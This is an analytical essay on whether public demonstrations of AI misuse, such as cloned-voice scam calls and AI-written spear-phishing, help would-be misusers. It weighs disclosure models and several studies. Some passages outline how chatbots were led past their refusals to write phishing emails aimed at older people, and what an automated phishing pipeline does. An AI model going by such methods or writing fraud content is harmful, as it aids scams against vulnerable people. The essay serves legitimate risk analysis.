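# Do Public Demonstrations of AI Misuse Help Would-Be Misusers?

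## How could a demonstration of AI misuse help a misuser?

A demonstration of AI misuse is meant to inform or warn people by showing publicly that someone can use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm. Demonstrators, who make the demonstrations and decide what to release, include researchers, journalists, campaigners, AI companies and governments. Common subjects are phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), cloned voices and mass-produced disinformation. Demonstrators hope that the public, companies or lawmakers will respond in time. But fraudsters and propagandists can see the same material, and it may help them.

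Suppose a consumer organisation wants to warn families about voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a speaker from a recording. An employee, Anna, lets a colleague take a short clip of her voice from a public video and put it through a commercial cloning product. The colleague phones Anna's father, who has consented to a test without knowing what it involves. The cloned voice asks him to send money at once, and he agrees. The organisation publishes a film of the call, with advice to hang up and ring back on a known number.

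Now a fraudster sees the film and starts making such calls. Both the cloning product and the film may have helped, and it is easy to credit one with the work of the other. Uplift is the increase in a misuser's ability or willingness to do harm, compared with what it would have been otherwise. Demonstration uplift is the part that publishing the demonstration causes, as distinct from the part that the AI model causes. Some made-up figures show the difference. If the fraudsters of one city deceive 10 families a month without cloning software, 60 with it, and 63 once the film is out, then the software accounts for 50 of the extra victims and the film for 3. (The families who hang up because they saw the film belong in a separate account, the one for defence.)

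A demonstration of AI misuse usually provides evidence about what models will do, but almost never about whether publishing it helps misusers. In July 2026, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 AI models on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave real assistance with making such a weapon or planning an attack. Those results are alarming, but they don't show whether publishing the test helped anyone.

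The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, call information high risk only if it adds a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. By that standard, the same film could have been hazardous in 2019 and close to harmless now.

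### Who makes demonstrations, and what for

Anna's employer closely resembles Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that published an assessment of voice cloning products from six companies in March 2025. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* states that the assessment aimed to make the companies add safeguards, such as a technical check that the speaker has consented, and to make regulators enforce existing consumer law.

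Academic demonstrators more often want material for defensive research. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it believed that imitating a malicious actor helps others understand the threat and build tools against it. By contrast, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI was then holding back over fears of misuse. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make holding it back pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed people from both projects and describe the work in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

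Campaigners tend to aim their demonstrations at people who have never used the technology. The group CivAI runs a website where visitors can watch a phishing email being tailored to a celebrity or fictional character, make a deepfake (a realistic synthetic image) of themselves in five seconds, and see fake personalised tweets that discourage voting. It has written accompanying articles with organisations such as the National Center for State Courts and the Global Cyber Alliance, so its intended audience evidently includes court staff and security professionals.

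These purposes need very different amounts of material. Thirty seconds of audio is enough to alarm a parent, but a laboratory training a detector of cloned voices needs thousands of samples or the model itself.

### Levels of detail

The consumer organisation could stop at any of the following points, and each includes most of what comes before it.

1. A bare claim. The organisation announces that a cloned voice can fool a close relative, and leaves it at that.
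2. Results. It repeats the test with twenty families and publishes the score: fourteen parents agreed to send money.
3. Samples. It plays the cloned voice, or the whole call. Listeners can judge the quality for themselves. They also hear what the caller said, so a sample gives away part of the script whether or not the organisation meant it to.
4. An outline of the method. The film explains that a short public clip went into an ordinary commercial product, and that the caller pretended there was an emergency.
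5. Exact instructions: which product, what kind of clip, which settings, what to say and in what order.
6. Code. A programmer at the organisation writes software that joins the steps together, and publishes it so that others can rerun the test.
7. A working tool, in which the user supplies a recording and a telephone number and the software does the rest.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar ladder for AI research in general, from basic results through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. A skilled engineer can often work back from a published result, while someone with no skills needs the finished tool. This applies to both defenders and attackers. They also caution that even a publication without code will often prompt other people to do the further work that makes the method easy to use.

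With consumer AI, the gap between levels 4 and 5 is smaller than it looks. Anna's colleague didn't need to write any code, because a company had already written it and put it behind a sign-up page. Once viewers learn from the film that an ordinary commercial product was enough, they know most of the method and can work out the rest with some trial and error.

### Routes from publication to harm

A demonstration can help a misuser by teaching a method, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about publication. Bostrom, who sorts information hazards by the form in which the information travels, calls this a data hazard, meaning that specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a risk once they spread. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that the piece that is hardest to discover carries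 the greatest hazard, since revealing it saves the misuser the most work. In voice fraud, the software settings are easy to discover, but a story that reliably stops a frightened parent from thinking might be hard to find. A demonstrator who blurs the screen to hide the settings can still reveal the story through the audio.

Supplying code is also a data hazard, but an unusual one, because the software replaces skill the recipient would otherwise have to learn. Released code is also hard to withdraw, since anyone may already have copied it. The Grover team at first published the dataset and the code for building the model, but gave the larger trained versions only to researchers who asked by email. Several months later, it released those versions to everyone.

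A demonstration may help a misuser by suggesting an idea, even if it gives no method. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. For example, a suitably prepared developer may need only the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Similarly, someone who already runs telephone scams with a human actor may need only the idea of using a cloned voice.

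Proving that the act works is a further step, which Bostrom treats under the same heading. Showing that something is possible can make others more likely to try it, because they worry less about wasting their effort. Suppose a fraudster has thought of cloning voices but doubts that a father would be fooled. If an attempt costs 100 dollars in time and fees and brings in 1,000 when it succeeds, it is profitable only when the chance of success is above one in ten. A fraudster who guesses one in twenty stays away. After reading that fourteen parents in twenty agreed to pay, the same person has good reason to start, despite having learned no technique. A demonstration at level 2 of the ladder can therefore lead someone to attempt the misuse, even though it looks harmless to a reader checking for instructions.

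Terrorism offers some support for the idea that misusers care whether a method works. Writing in CTC Sentinel, Bergen cites other scholars' findings that terrorists typically favour accessible, reliable technologies, and that they are capable adopters but seldom pioneers. The gunman who killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 used ordinary semi-automatic weapons, while the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI traced to one of America's leading biological weapons researchers, killed five. A convincing demonstration matters to people who choose technologies for their reliability. But an expert's success is poor evidence that an amateur could do the same. Bergen also describes militants in Britain, Germany and India who tried to produce the poison ricin, or gathered material for it, and none of them ever deployed it.

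A demonstration can also help a misuser by drawing attention to methods that work. Bostrom observes that an adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, and that pointing out the potent ones shortens the search, even if all of them are already public. He calls this an attention hazard. The Consumer Reports study is a small, clear example. It named all six products and found that four of them lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), those four only required the user to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming a legal right to the voice. A fraudster could have learned this by signing up for all six, which might take an afternoon, so the help the study gave was real but very small. The same list of names also put pressure on the companies that could fix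 the problem.

Publicity is harder to justify when the tool is made for criminals, because its seller wants the attention and will not be shamed into adding safeguards. WormGPT was a chatbot that its maker sold to criminals in 2023. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of misuse reported in the media, includes among its examples the news that WormGPT "can be used to craft effective phishing emails". Most readers will take that as a warning, but a few will take it as a favourable review from a source they have no reason to distrust.

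The last route is normalisation, the process by which people come to see an act as common or acceptable. Bostrom's typology includes two hazards of this kind. A template hazard arises when people imitate a model they are shown, often without noticing, and his main example is bad role models. A norm hazard arises when information upsets the shared expectations that a good norm depends on, and his example is corruption. Honesty stops being worthwhile when people believe that everyone takes bribes, so even a true report about how many people take bribes can lead more people to take them. The same mechanism applies readily to fake reviews and cloned endorsements.

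Normalisation probably matters least for acts that everyone recognises as crimes, such as robbing Anna's father. Marchal and colleagues found a growing class of milder uses, for instance in political outreach and self-promotion, that are neither overtly malicious nor clearly against a product's terms, yet blur the line between authenticity and deception. A campaign volunteer who is unsure whether such a use is acceptable will look at what others do, including playful demonstrations by respectable organisations.

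### The al-Zawahiri memo

These mechanisms are theoretical, and showing that offenders copy what others publish requires separate evidence. But in one historical document, a misuser credits a warning with drawing his attention. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul that, according to the seller, came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna and published by the Combating Terrorism Center, describes their contents. In a message to Atif of 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, another of the group's leaders, wrote that they had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Their enemies, he explained, kept saying how worried they were that anyone could make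 such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get. The next month the two men started a chemical and biological programme with a budget of 2,000 to 4,000 dollars.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri was possibly thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. His demonstration used a prop to illustrate a bare claim and included no method.

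The memo is good evidence that, in this case, attention came before the search for methods. In a private message, with no public to impress, a senior planner traced his interest to his opponents' expressions of fear. He then turned to the open literature, as Bostrom's account would predict, and one book led him to a list of journal articles and further books.

It proves much less about cause. The former CIA director George Tenet dated al-Qaeda's interest to an actual attack, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's release of sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, rather than to a public warning. Al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in the same years, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack*, it began trying to acquire nuclear and radiological material. It might well have arrived at anthrax without Cohen.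 Lewis and colleagues write that American concern "prompted" the programme, but al-Zawahiri's sentence doesn't support that claim, because he wrote only about becoming aware. Nobody knows what al-Qaeda would have done without the warnings.

The warnings did not give al-Qaeda any ability either. The Pakistani microbiologist it recruited could not obtain a strain that causes disease. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion began. Pita and Gunaratna point out that even military programmes have struggled to produce anthrax spores in quantity. Al-Zawahiri had noticed the claim that these weapons were simple to make, but it was false for a group like his. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so the episode is a borderline case. It also suggests that an exaggerated warning can make a misuser more willing without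 making them more able, and may even lead them to pursue a method that won't work.

That offers little reassurance about demonstrations of AI misuse. Al-Qaeda was interested but did not have the bacterium it needed, whereas a fraudster who becomes interested in cloned voices only has to sign up for a service that makes them.

### Why one precaution does not cover every route

The standard precaution is to publish the finding but redact the instructions. This keeps a demonstration from teaching the method, and withholding code keeps it from supplying the tool. But if the consumer organisation removes the product's name, the settings and the script from its film, the father still agrees to pay, so the film still proves that the method can work. It also conveys the idea as clearly as before, and if the film is a success, it will draw a million people's attention to that idea.

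Each of the other routes needs its own remedy, and some of the remedies cost the demonstrator something:

- For the idea, the useful precaution comes before publication, when the demonstrator checks whether the idea is new. If newspapers have described the fraud for years, there is nothing left to protect. If nobody has thought of it, no amount of blurring will help.
- Against proof, a demonstrator can include the failures and show the defence at work. A film in which six parents ring back and expose the caller lowers the payoff that a fraudster expects. It is also less frightening, which a campaigner may not want.
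- A demonstrator who has found a lax product can tell the company first and publish the name after a fix. Leaving the name out for good protects the company as well as the public, and removes the pressure to fix anything.
- With a criminal tool there is no responsible company to tell. The demonstrator can describe the type of tool, leave out the brand, and avoid any verdict on how well it works.

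A demonstration can draw misusers' attention to a technique, and secrecy can make this problem worse. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues similarly warn about late attempts at secrecy in biology, because bad actors can learn which approaches experts fear most from a loud public argument over whether scientists should have released something. A press release announcing that a technique is too dangerous to describe draws attention in the same way. A quieter release to a narrower audience helps, but demonstrators whose purpose is to raise the alarm will find that hard to accept.

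Changing a demonstration's tone and framing can reduce normalisation, but redaction hardly helps. The film can dwell on what the fraud did to the father instead of on how clever the trick was, and it can avoid suggesting that everybody is doing this now. The demonstrator's interests conflict on this last point, because "This is happening everywhere" is the sentence most likely to move a legislator and, on Bostrom's account of norms, also the most likely to persuade someone who is wavering that abstaining is foolish.

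### The sceptic's opening point

One objection is that most misusers already have both the tools and the idea. Marchal and colleagues examined 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that the majority involved easily accessible capabilities and minimal technical expertise. The reported attacks on AI systems themselves, which do take skill, were mostly demonstrations by researchers. On this evidence, hardly any misusers used the sophisticated techniques that researchers worry about publishing, at least in that period. When Consumer Reports published its study, it noted that scammers had already used cloned voices to impersonate family members in distress.

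Misusers also teach one another. Bergen cites interviews that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted with 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had come to train them in person. People who get this training have little need for an awareness campaign. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, meaning that the would-be attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication.

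The sceptic's point is strong for some routes and weak for others. If anyone can sign up for the tool, the sceptic is right that teaching and code add little. But people may still hold back because they haven't thought of the misuse, doubt that it works, or feel that decent people don't do it. Publicity can change all of these without passing on any skill. Marchal and colleagues counted people who had already misused AI, so their evidence also leaves out those whom a demonstration might prompt to start. Lewis and colleagues argue that where the likely misusers are numerous and unsophisticated, publicising even an easily rediscovered insight can be risky, because many of them would never have found it alone. Telephone fraud has many unsophisticated perpetrators, though the sceptic can answer that news reports of real frauds would reach them even without the example of Anna's father.

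## When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

The sceptic's argument depends on how many would-be misusers already know what a demonstration would show them, and how many of the others could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe consider both questions within a wider framework, in which they compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They count only effects on misuse. Openness also helps science and makes laboratories easier to hold to account, so a publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth having.

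### What attackers gain

The sceptic relies on the possibility that attackers would get the knowledge even without publication. They may discover it themselves, which takes expertise and money, or learn it from other attackers, in which case one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this possibility by the most capable attackers. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could do the work unaided, but plenty of other wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power. The benefit to attackers also depends on what the demonstrator releases. Many people can rebuild a system from a paper that describes it, though few of them could have come up with the idea.

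Attackers who learn something new from a publication must still be able to use it. They have to come across the publication and understand it, and a film about Anna's father will reach people who would never open a conference paper. The publication also has to contain enough of what the crime requires. The film shows how to imitate a daughter, but a fraudster also needs telephone numbers and a way to receive and keep the money. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, describes this dull work of administration and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses.

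Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. A fraudster can learn what to avoid from a published account of how a detector recognises cloned voices. Knowledge of attacks, however, doesn't always help defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium won't help anyone build a better bunker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the concern that whole research programmes on AI for defence may speed up attacks as well.

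The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose three people with bad intentions watch the film. The first can barely use a computer and can't apply what it shows. The second learns nothing because their gang has been cloning voices for a year. The third runs telephone scams with a human actor and could have a cloned voice working by the evening, so this person gets nearly all the demonstration uplift.

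The range of attackers who gain from a publication depends on the knowledge it contains. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If a program does all the work, the range includes "script kiddies", novices who run other people's code without understanding it. Releasing a trained model also helps people who couldn't have paid for the training. Commercial voice cloning helps even attackers with little skill. Skill level is a better guide to who gains from a published method than to who gains from proof that an attack works, because proof can encourage even a gang that already has the skill.

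### What defenders gain

Defenders may already know about the misuse, too. A report of one weakness is valuable if a system has hundreds of hidden ones, but a warning is redundant if a technology has a single obvious misuse. With voice cloning, it depends on who the defender is. A bank's fraud department has probably known about the misuse for years, while Anna's father had never thought about it. Shevlane and Dafoe expect that when misuse happens on a large digital platform, the company running the platform is the most likely to discover the problem without help.

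Defenders who do learn something from a publication still need a remedy, and someone has to look for it. Publication helps if it draws in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. There may be no remedy if the weakness is fundamental to the system or the attack overwhelms any defence. A remedy also has to reach the people at risk without too much expense or effort, which is easy when the owner of a website can change its code and hard when millions of people must change their behaviour. Software tends to do well on these points because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

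People's trust in a familiar voice is a weakness that is hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a 2019 case in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. People identify one another by voice because it nearly always works, and no software update can remove that habit. A family can agree to call back on a known number, but they have to remember to do so while a caller is trying to frighten them. Automatic detection would mean monitoring private calls, and the detector would sometimes be wrong. If one call in a million used a cloned voice and the detector misjudged one ordinary call in a thousand, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for every call that used a cloned voice.

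For reasons like these, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will promote misuse more than it prevents it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on general features of the field, not on measurements. Their example may also leave defenders more room than they suggest. People's habit of trusting voices is hard to change, but a voice-cloning company can introduce a consent check for all its customers at once, as Consumer Reports wanted. That would protect Anna's father for as long as fraudsters depend on companies that respond to pressure.

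### Earlier models of disclosure

The legal scholar Peter Swire had addressed the general problem sixteen years earlier. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasted the programmers' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' cliché that loose lips sink ships. The paper itself, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders.

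| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Programmers and soldiers disagree about secrecy partly because they face different attacks. Secrecy protects a military base best the first time someone attacks it, but it protects a mass-market program poorly because hackers can probe their own copy repeatedly, with little effort, until they find what the maker hid. Telephone fraud is more like attacking a program. A fraudster can call a thousand families and learn something from each refusal, so once anyone has started trying, keeping quiet about what fools people delays fraudsters only briefly.

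Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when they are numerous outsiders, when no private channel reaches only them, and when nobody can order them to adopt a defence. Families meet all three conditions. But Shevlane and Dafoe see the lack of central control as a reason to expect little from disclosure. Both views can be right, since publicity may be the only way to warn families and most may still ignore it.

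Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. Some of this information is general and helps both sides search for undiscovered weaknesses. Releasing it is worthwhile if the government and its many outside analysts can find and fix weaknesses faster than terrorists can find them. For example, public data on fingerprint readers let two researchers find a flaw in American border checks and a remedy that the border programme began to adopt.

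Other information is specific to a target and reveals a weakness that the government already knows about. Shapiro and Siegel recommend releasing this information when terrorists probably know of the weakness and the protective gain is large, and withholding it when terrorists probably don't know and the gain is small. To estimate roughly what terrorists know, Shapiro and Siegel suggest checking whether a casual observer could notice the weakness or an internet search would reveal it. Anyone can notice that people trust familiar voices, so the decision for Anna's employer depends on the protective gain.

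Shapiro and Siegel are optimistic about openness largely because a whole society has far more analysts than a terrorist group. That advantage helps less against cloned voices, because families already have a good remedy and more analysts won't make them use it.

Officials and researchers also have different incentives. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 American homeland security officials, 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. Officials therefore have a reason to keep too much secret. Researchers and campaigners are probably inclined to publish too much, because they get credit for striking demonstrations and seldom hear about the frauds that follow.

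### A worked example

*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called the 2004 model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks things as high or low without giving them numbers. All the numbers below are invented, but even invented numbers make it easier to see which factors matter.

Suppose 1,000 people with bad intent watch the film. Of these, 100 didn't already know what it shows, and 30 of those can apply it. Each of the 30 commits two extra 5,000-dollar frauds in the following year.

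Added harm = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 × 5,000 dollars = 300,000 dollars

Voice fraud costs families 50 million dollars a year. A fifth of those losses fall on people who don't already know the advice in the film, and following that advice prevents half of a person's losses. Adoption is the share of these people who follow the advice because of the film.

Prevented harm = 50 million dollars × 0.2 × 0.5 × adoption = 5 million dollars × adoption

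The film adds 300,000 dollars of harm, so it is worth publishing only if it prevents more than that. It prevents losses of 500,000 dollars at 10% adoption but only 100,000 dollars at 2%, and it breaks even at 6%.

The break-even point of 6% is a share of everyone who needed the advice, including people who never saw the film. If the film reaches a fifth of them, 30% of those viewers have to act on the advice. Shapiro and Siegel also point out that protecting one target can send attackers to another. If fraudsters recover a third of what they lose by ringing other families, the break-even point rises to 9%.

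The Goldilocks zone also affects this calculation, because the figure of three in ten has to describe the 100 people who lacked the knowledge, and they are likely to be less capable than the other 900. A demonstrator who bases the figure on the skill of a typical fraudster will overestimate the harm.

### What capable AI assistants change

A viewer who doesn't understand part of the film can now ask an AI assistant to explain it. If assistants double the share of people able to apply the knowledge, from 0.3 to 0.6, the added harm doubles to 600,000 dollars and the break-even point doubles to 12%. But a fraudster can also ask an assistant about voice cloning without seeing any film. If that halves the share who lacked the knowledge, from 0.1 to 0.05, the harm added by the film returns to its original 300,000 dollars. Total fraud may still have risen steeply, but because of the assistants rather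 than the film.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is better for the rise in ability, though it doesn't establish a doubling. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading language models outperformed a control group on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The models alone often did even better, which suggests that the user's own skill matters less and less on such tasks.

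The result was weaker for physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, where access to language models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks. Novices with access did get further through the steps than those without it. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect, and models have improved since mid-2025.

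Cybercriminals seem to have gained less than either experiment suggests. Hughes and colleagues drew on nearly 98,000 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. Beginners found little use for AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts, while people who could already program saved time. A further sample, up to July 2026, showed much wider use of AI for coding, but users still needed substantial expertise to get anything useful from it. Forum posts are incomplete evidence, since professional fraud operations don't discuss their work there and successful users have little reason to post.

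*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to reconcile these findings by separating how well a system performs a harmful task from whether anyone uses it for that purpose. The biology studies measured performance, and the forum study looked for evidence of use. A novice who could do the work with an assistant's help may still find it easier to buy a script.

The evidence that fewer people now lack the knowledge is weaker. The trade in ready-made scripts shows that a lot of know-how circulates among criminals, but that trade is older than AI assistants, and none of these studies measured how many people had learned something new from an assistant. Hughes and colleagues also found that forum talk about voice cloning in offensive social engineering was mostly about news reports, so at least some potential offenders still hear about such uses from the press. An assistant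 can easily supply a missing method, but it mainly answers the questions people ask, and someone who has never thought of cloning a voice is unlikely to ask about it. A demonstrator therefore shouldn't assume that the two changes cancel, especially when the demonstration contains a new idea.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

If another group will soon publish the same thing, the stakes of the decision are lower but publication is no more attractive, though demonstrators sometimes argue that holding back is then pointless. Suppose a rival organisation will release an equivalent film in six months. Anna's employer is then responsible for only half a year of added harm, or 150,000 dollars. But the rival film would give the same warning, so the prevented harm also halves and the break-even point stays at 6%.

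Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument that others will publish anyway, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups hold the same dangerous result and each publishes because the other nine will, each can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference, even though together they caused all the harm.

This is a good reply where the groups can keep to a common rule. But demonstrations of AI misuse come from journalists, campaigners, companies and students as well as researchers, and no single body sets rules for them all. A group that stays silent alone gives up its chance to warn people sooner and may prevent very little misuse. A rule for the whole field could instead allow demonstrators to publish their results and advice but not their code. A demonstrator could want everyone to follow that rule, and can follow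 it even if others don't.

Shevlane and Dafoe go too far when they also disregard the claim that a publication adds little to the existing literature. A rule adopted today cannot withdraw what is already in print. If a demonstrator shows that newspapers have described a fraud for years, that is evidence of counterfactual possession, meaning that misusers would have the knowledge anyway, which their own framework counts. Their advice to judge a line of work by the methods likely to grow out of it is sounder, since a series of small additions can produce a usable tool.

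The claim that attackers will get something anyway often means only that they will get it later, and some will wait much longer than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for the release of downloadable AI models. If a group finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release raises the group's chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount. With illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, release raises the chance after one year by 39 percentage points for the adversaries, 50 for the defenders, and nearly 100 for opportunists with no other route. The claim may therefore be fair for sophisticated adversaries but quite wrong for opportunists.

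*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. It justifies publishing its measurements partly on the ground that would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how or observe it in use. Hughes and colleagues provide some support for this, having found forum users trading experiments on how to get chatbots to mention their brands. The paper nevertheless withholds its templates for generating content, because they would directly lower the barrier to misuse. The templates could be all that a newcomer needs, though they would add little for a firm that already sells this service.

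## What did phishing and voice cloning demonstrations give away?

Withholding a template protects people only if misusers can't rebuild it from the rest of the publication. Demonstrations of phishing and voice cloning differ widely in how much they disclose. One research team withheld its software and its instructions to the AI model, while a group of campaigners published complete scripts for fraudulent phone calls.

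### Tailored phishing emails

Researchers automated spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person or group) well before ChatGPT. In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully presented SNAP_R, a program that learned from social media posts to write messages for individual Twitter users. They reported success rates of 30% to 66%, according to *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026). They also released the code, so anyone with some programming skill could try it.

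In February 2026, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published a much more careful experiment in a journal, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They tested four kinds of email on 101 people from in and around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards. The first group got ordinary spam, with the links made safe. The second got an email that human experts had written to suit the whole group. For the third, a program looked each person up online, wrote an email for that person and sent it. The fourth group's emails came from the same program, but a researcher checked them and could correct them before they were sent.

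| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had about 25 members, so 13 or 14 people clicked in each of the last three. That is enough to show that the automated emails beat spam, but not that AI equals an expert. A formatting error also helped the experts. It altered 11 of their 24 emails, and 72% of the people who got those clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. But the experts wrote one email for everybody, while the program wrote a new one for each person, so an expert who had researched every target might have done better.

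Heiding and colleagues mainly used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the click rates reflect what AI could do two years ago. Newer models are probably at least as good at writing phishing emails.

The same models could also help detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is a very small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, which would make it useless in most offices, would still make no mistakes on 18 of them about one time in twenty. Claude caught all of the AI-written emails that had been sent to the participants, while GPT-4o caught only 15%.

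Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Their program took about 260 hours to develop, which would cost $16,120 at an engineer's wage. In their middle scenario, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, and the average payment is $136.

Expected takings per email = 0.538 × 0.0235 × 136 dollars = 1.72 dollars

Running costs and a minute of labour at the average global wage reduce this to about 1.63 dollars, so the program pays for itself after 9,878 emails. The weak point in this estimate is the 2.35%, which is the rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales. Heiding and colleagues used it because nobody has a credible figure for fraud. At the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, the fraudster has to send 45,860 emails to break even. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge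 that this probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

That calculation also gives a rough dollar value for what the researchers withheld. The article describes each stage of the program, names the models, and lists the kinds of public information it gathered, the principles of persuasion it used, and the time of day the emails went out. It prints sample emails and explains in a sentence how the researchers got past most models' refusals. They withheld the source code and the final prompt (more than 2,000 characters of instructions to the model), but offered to help other researchers replicate the work. A fraudster with the code would have saved most of the 16,120 dollars and, in the middle scenario, made money almost from the first email. Without it, a competent programmer had a good plan but still faced several months of part-time work. AI coding assistants have probably shortened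 that work since 2024, making the code worth less to a fraudster today.

The plan was already public by February 2026. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) had given the same click rates, list of the program's functions and 50-fold estimate more than a year earlier, so the journal article can have added very little demonstration uplift.

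### The Reuters test

Fred Heiding also worked with Reuters journalists on a test described in *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025). The reporters asked six well-known chatbots for emails that would cheat older people and picked nine of the several dozen results. Heiding sent several of these to each of 108 older volunteers, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

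Reuters compared this with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the test emails its clients sent to their own staff succeeded. But Proofpoint counted emails, while Reuters counted people who had each received several, so the rate per email in the Reuters test was presumably below 11%. The reporters also acknowledge that they chose the emails that looked most persuasive. The test shows that ordinary chatbots will write phishing emails that some older people fall for, but it can't show how much the AI contributed, because nobody received an email written by a human fraudster.

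Reuters published far more than that finding. It named all six chatbots and reported which ones had written emails that drew clicks, but warned readers not to treat this as a ranking. It printed passages from several emails and described the offer in one that had worked on a volunteer. It also quoted some of the reporters' requests word for word, including ones that had overcome a refusal, and reported the chatbots' advice on when to send the emails and how to delay a victim's suspicion.

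An organised gang probably learned nothing from the article. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT there. A beginner working alone got more from it, including sample wording, a choice of products and a way past the refusals. But the refusals were so erratic that a persistent beginner would probably have got past them unaided. The advice on delaying suspicion may have been more useful, because a beginner might not have thought to ask for it.

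One company, Google, said it had retrained its chatbot Gemini after Reuters told it that Gemini had written a phishing email. Reuters had to show Google what the chatbot did, and the prospect of an article probably encouraged a quick response, but Google didn't need the public to see the request in order to act.

### Text messages

Francia and colleagues published a smaller test in August 2026. Each of 25 people read 12 text messages written for them personally, six by GPT-4 and six by students, most of whom were studying cybersecurity. The participants ranked the printed messages by how likely they would be to click, and marked the point above which they would click. They placed 28% of the GPT-4 messages and 21% of the students' messages above that point. The true difference could be from 3 percentage points in the students' favour to 16 in GPT-4's, so the test doesn't establish that either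 wrote better messages.

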